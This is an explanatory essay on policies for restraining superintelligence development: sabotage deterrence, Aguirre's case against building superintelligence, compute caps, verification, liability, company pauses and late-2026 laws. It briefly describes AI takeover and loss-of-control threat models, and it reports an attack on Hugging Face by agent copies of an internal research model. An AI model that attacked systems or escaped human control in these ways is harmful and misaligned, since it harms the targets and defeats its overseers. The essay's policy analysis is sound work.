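Critics doubt that states could restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may misjudge a rival's progress. Satellites can photograph a data center, for example, but not a better algorithm. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that even a successful attack might only delay a project if its staff and algorithms survived. Training spread across many sites would be harder both to monitor and to sabotage.

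False alarms could be as dangerous as missed bids for superintelligence. Suppose that one in 50 large AI projects is such a bid, and that intelligence agencies recognize 90% of the bids but also mistake 5% of ordinary projects for one. Only about 27% of the projects they identify would be real bids. If governments attacked every project identified, nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit something less dangerous, and any of them could start a war.

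At best, MAIM would restrain states with large data centers. It would do nothing about a terrorist with a downloaded model, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want to restrict access to chips and the weights of dangerous models.

### The case for not building superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should not build superintelligence, at least until they know how to control it. In his view the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable, but it can do only one thing and doesn't act by itself. Aguirre would encourage tools like this and forbid systems that combine all three qualities at a superhuman level.

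*Control Inversion* (2025) argues that winning the race to superintelligence would not give the winner power. It compares the people in charge to a chief executive whose company operates many times faster than the executive can think. Most decisions would have to be made without the executive, even though the executive would formally be in charge.

If Aguirre is right, even a selfish government has a reason to stop trying to build superintelligence, because the first to build it would be the first to lose control. Rivals would still need to check on one another, but none would gain from cheating. If leaders believe the first superintelligence would obey its owners, each has a strong reason to cheat. Evidence that alignment is working could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

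Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. If algorithms became only three times as efficient each year, a system that first took 10^27 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^24 five years later. So governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well.

Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so other states might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret program. This approach would stop working if AI systems took over the research, which companies are racing to achieve. A state may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military data centers, even if it has nothing to hide. However, the United States and the Soviet Union deeply mistrusted each other and still agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear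 sites under the START treaties.

Barnett admits that nobody can say when it will be too late. Governments don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable a model has to be before it can help build a catastrophic successor. He therefore recommends early measures that cost much less than a halt, such as recording where AI chips are, developing ways to tell training from ordinary use, and requiring companies to report dangerous abilities and incidents. These measures would be sensible even for a government that never expects to stop AI development, because it would need the same information to enforce milder rules.

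### Liability, outside testing and company restraint

A company will usually take more care if it has to pay for the damage it causes. Liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work. It is a much weaker deterrent to catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only 1% of its own value, or $1 billion. After an AI takeover, there might be no courts to make it pay anything.

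The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, so companies would pay for the risk before a catastrophe made payment impossible. Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm. That would give laboratories and data centers a strong reason to improve their security, though it would be harsh on organizations that cannot afford to.

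Outside testing can find problems before anyone gets hurt. FAR.AI's comparison of four models, for example, showed which companies had weak safeguards and that known methods could fix them. But many rules apply only when a company releases a model, and an article in Lawfare points out that some of the most serious future risks might come from models companies use internally. The attack on Hugging Face fits this concern, because most of the agents were copies of an internal research model.

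Lawfare also warns that government review may do little for safety if its standards are unknown and its legal authority is disputed. A company might then pass because it gets on well with officials. Published standards and a right of appeal would make this less likely.

Companies can also restrain themselves. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

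The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The small effect is unsurprising because other companies can keep training and Anthropic's own research goes on. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to fix a serious weakness, or if its rivals also delay. But one company acting alone cannot give the rest of the world much more time.

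Companies can hold back discoveries as well as models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announces no pause, but says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

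The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The lag figures support her argument. If other developers' models can find the same weaknesses a few months later, secrecy gives banks and software companies only those months to change their encryption, and they can use that time only if someone tells them what to change.

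### What binds anyone at the end of 2026

Anthropic could legally cancel its delay at any time. The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law prohibits training a more powerful model.

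The EU's law also shows how slow lawmaking can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal, while open-weight models take about three months to catch up with the frontier.

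The US government has sent mixed signals on AI regulation. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

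China already requires security assessments for many public AI services, largely to control content. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle. In the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The article doesn't commit China to any action, but it weakens the common argument that Chinese leaders would never take such a danger seriously.

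In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on a proposed "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so agreement there would cover most frontier developers. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it, so prompt disclosure of incidents would be useful even without penalties. A promise to keep AI under human control would be much less useful if nobody could inspect a state that broke it.

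### Rivals, careless countries and the price of enforcement

A state or company that slows AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. This is why Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint needs international verification.

The least careful country matters less for training AI models than for running them. A country that ignores the rules still needs a very large number of chips to train a frontier model, and other states can refuse to sell them, but it needs only a few to run a finished one. An American law that restricts open-weight models would not remove the copies of the Chinese model Kimi that people have already downloaded, and could not stop a Chinese company from releasing the next one.

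Enforcement becomes more intrusive as AI becomes cheaper to train. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect privacy and reviewing any controls periodically. That exemption is easy to maintain while dangerous training requires a building full of chips. If it eventually required only a few home computers, governments would have to either accept that they could no longer prevent it or move toward the universal surveillance that Bostrom described. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for each new release, or limit researchers' travel.

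Restrictions can also weaken defense. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes removed most of these limits. If they had lasted, ordinary people would have been easier targets for criminals.

Finally, a government that decides who may use the most capable AI has great power over everyone it excludes. A corrupt leader could use that power to suppress opponents, or a small group could seize the few permitted systems and use them to take control. Rules meant to prevent an AI takeover could therefore help a few people take over instead. Courts, time limits and a requirement that several independent bodies agree, as in Buterin's plan, make abuse harder, but they also slow the response to a real emergency.

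These dangers are smallest for rules that cover only the largest training projects, because such projects are few and already visible, and inspecting them would hardly affect anyone else's privacy. Controls on who may own an ordinary computer would intrude on nearly everyone and still miss many copies of a dangerous model, so protection is probably a better use of governments' effort against misuse that requires few resources.
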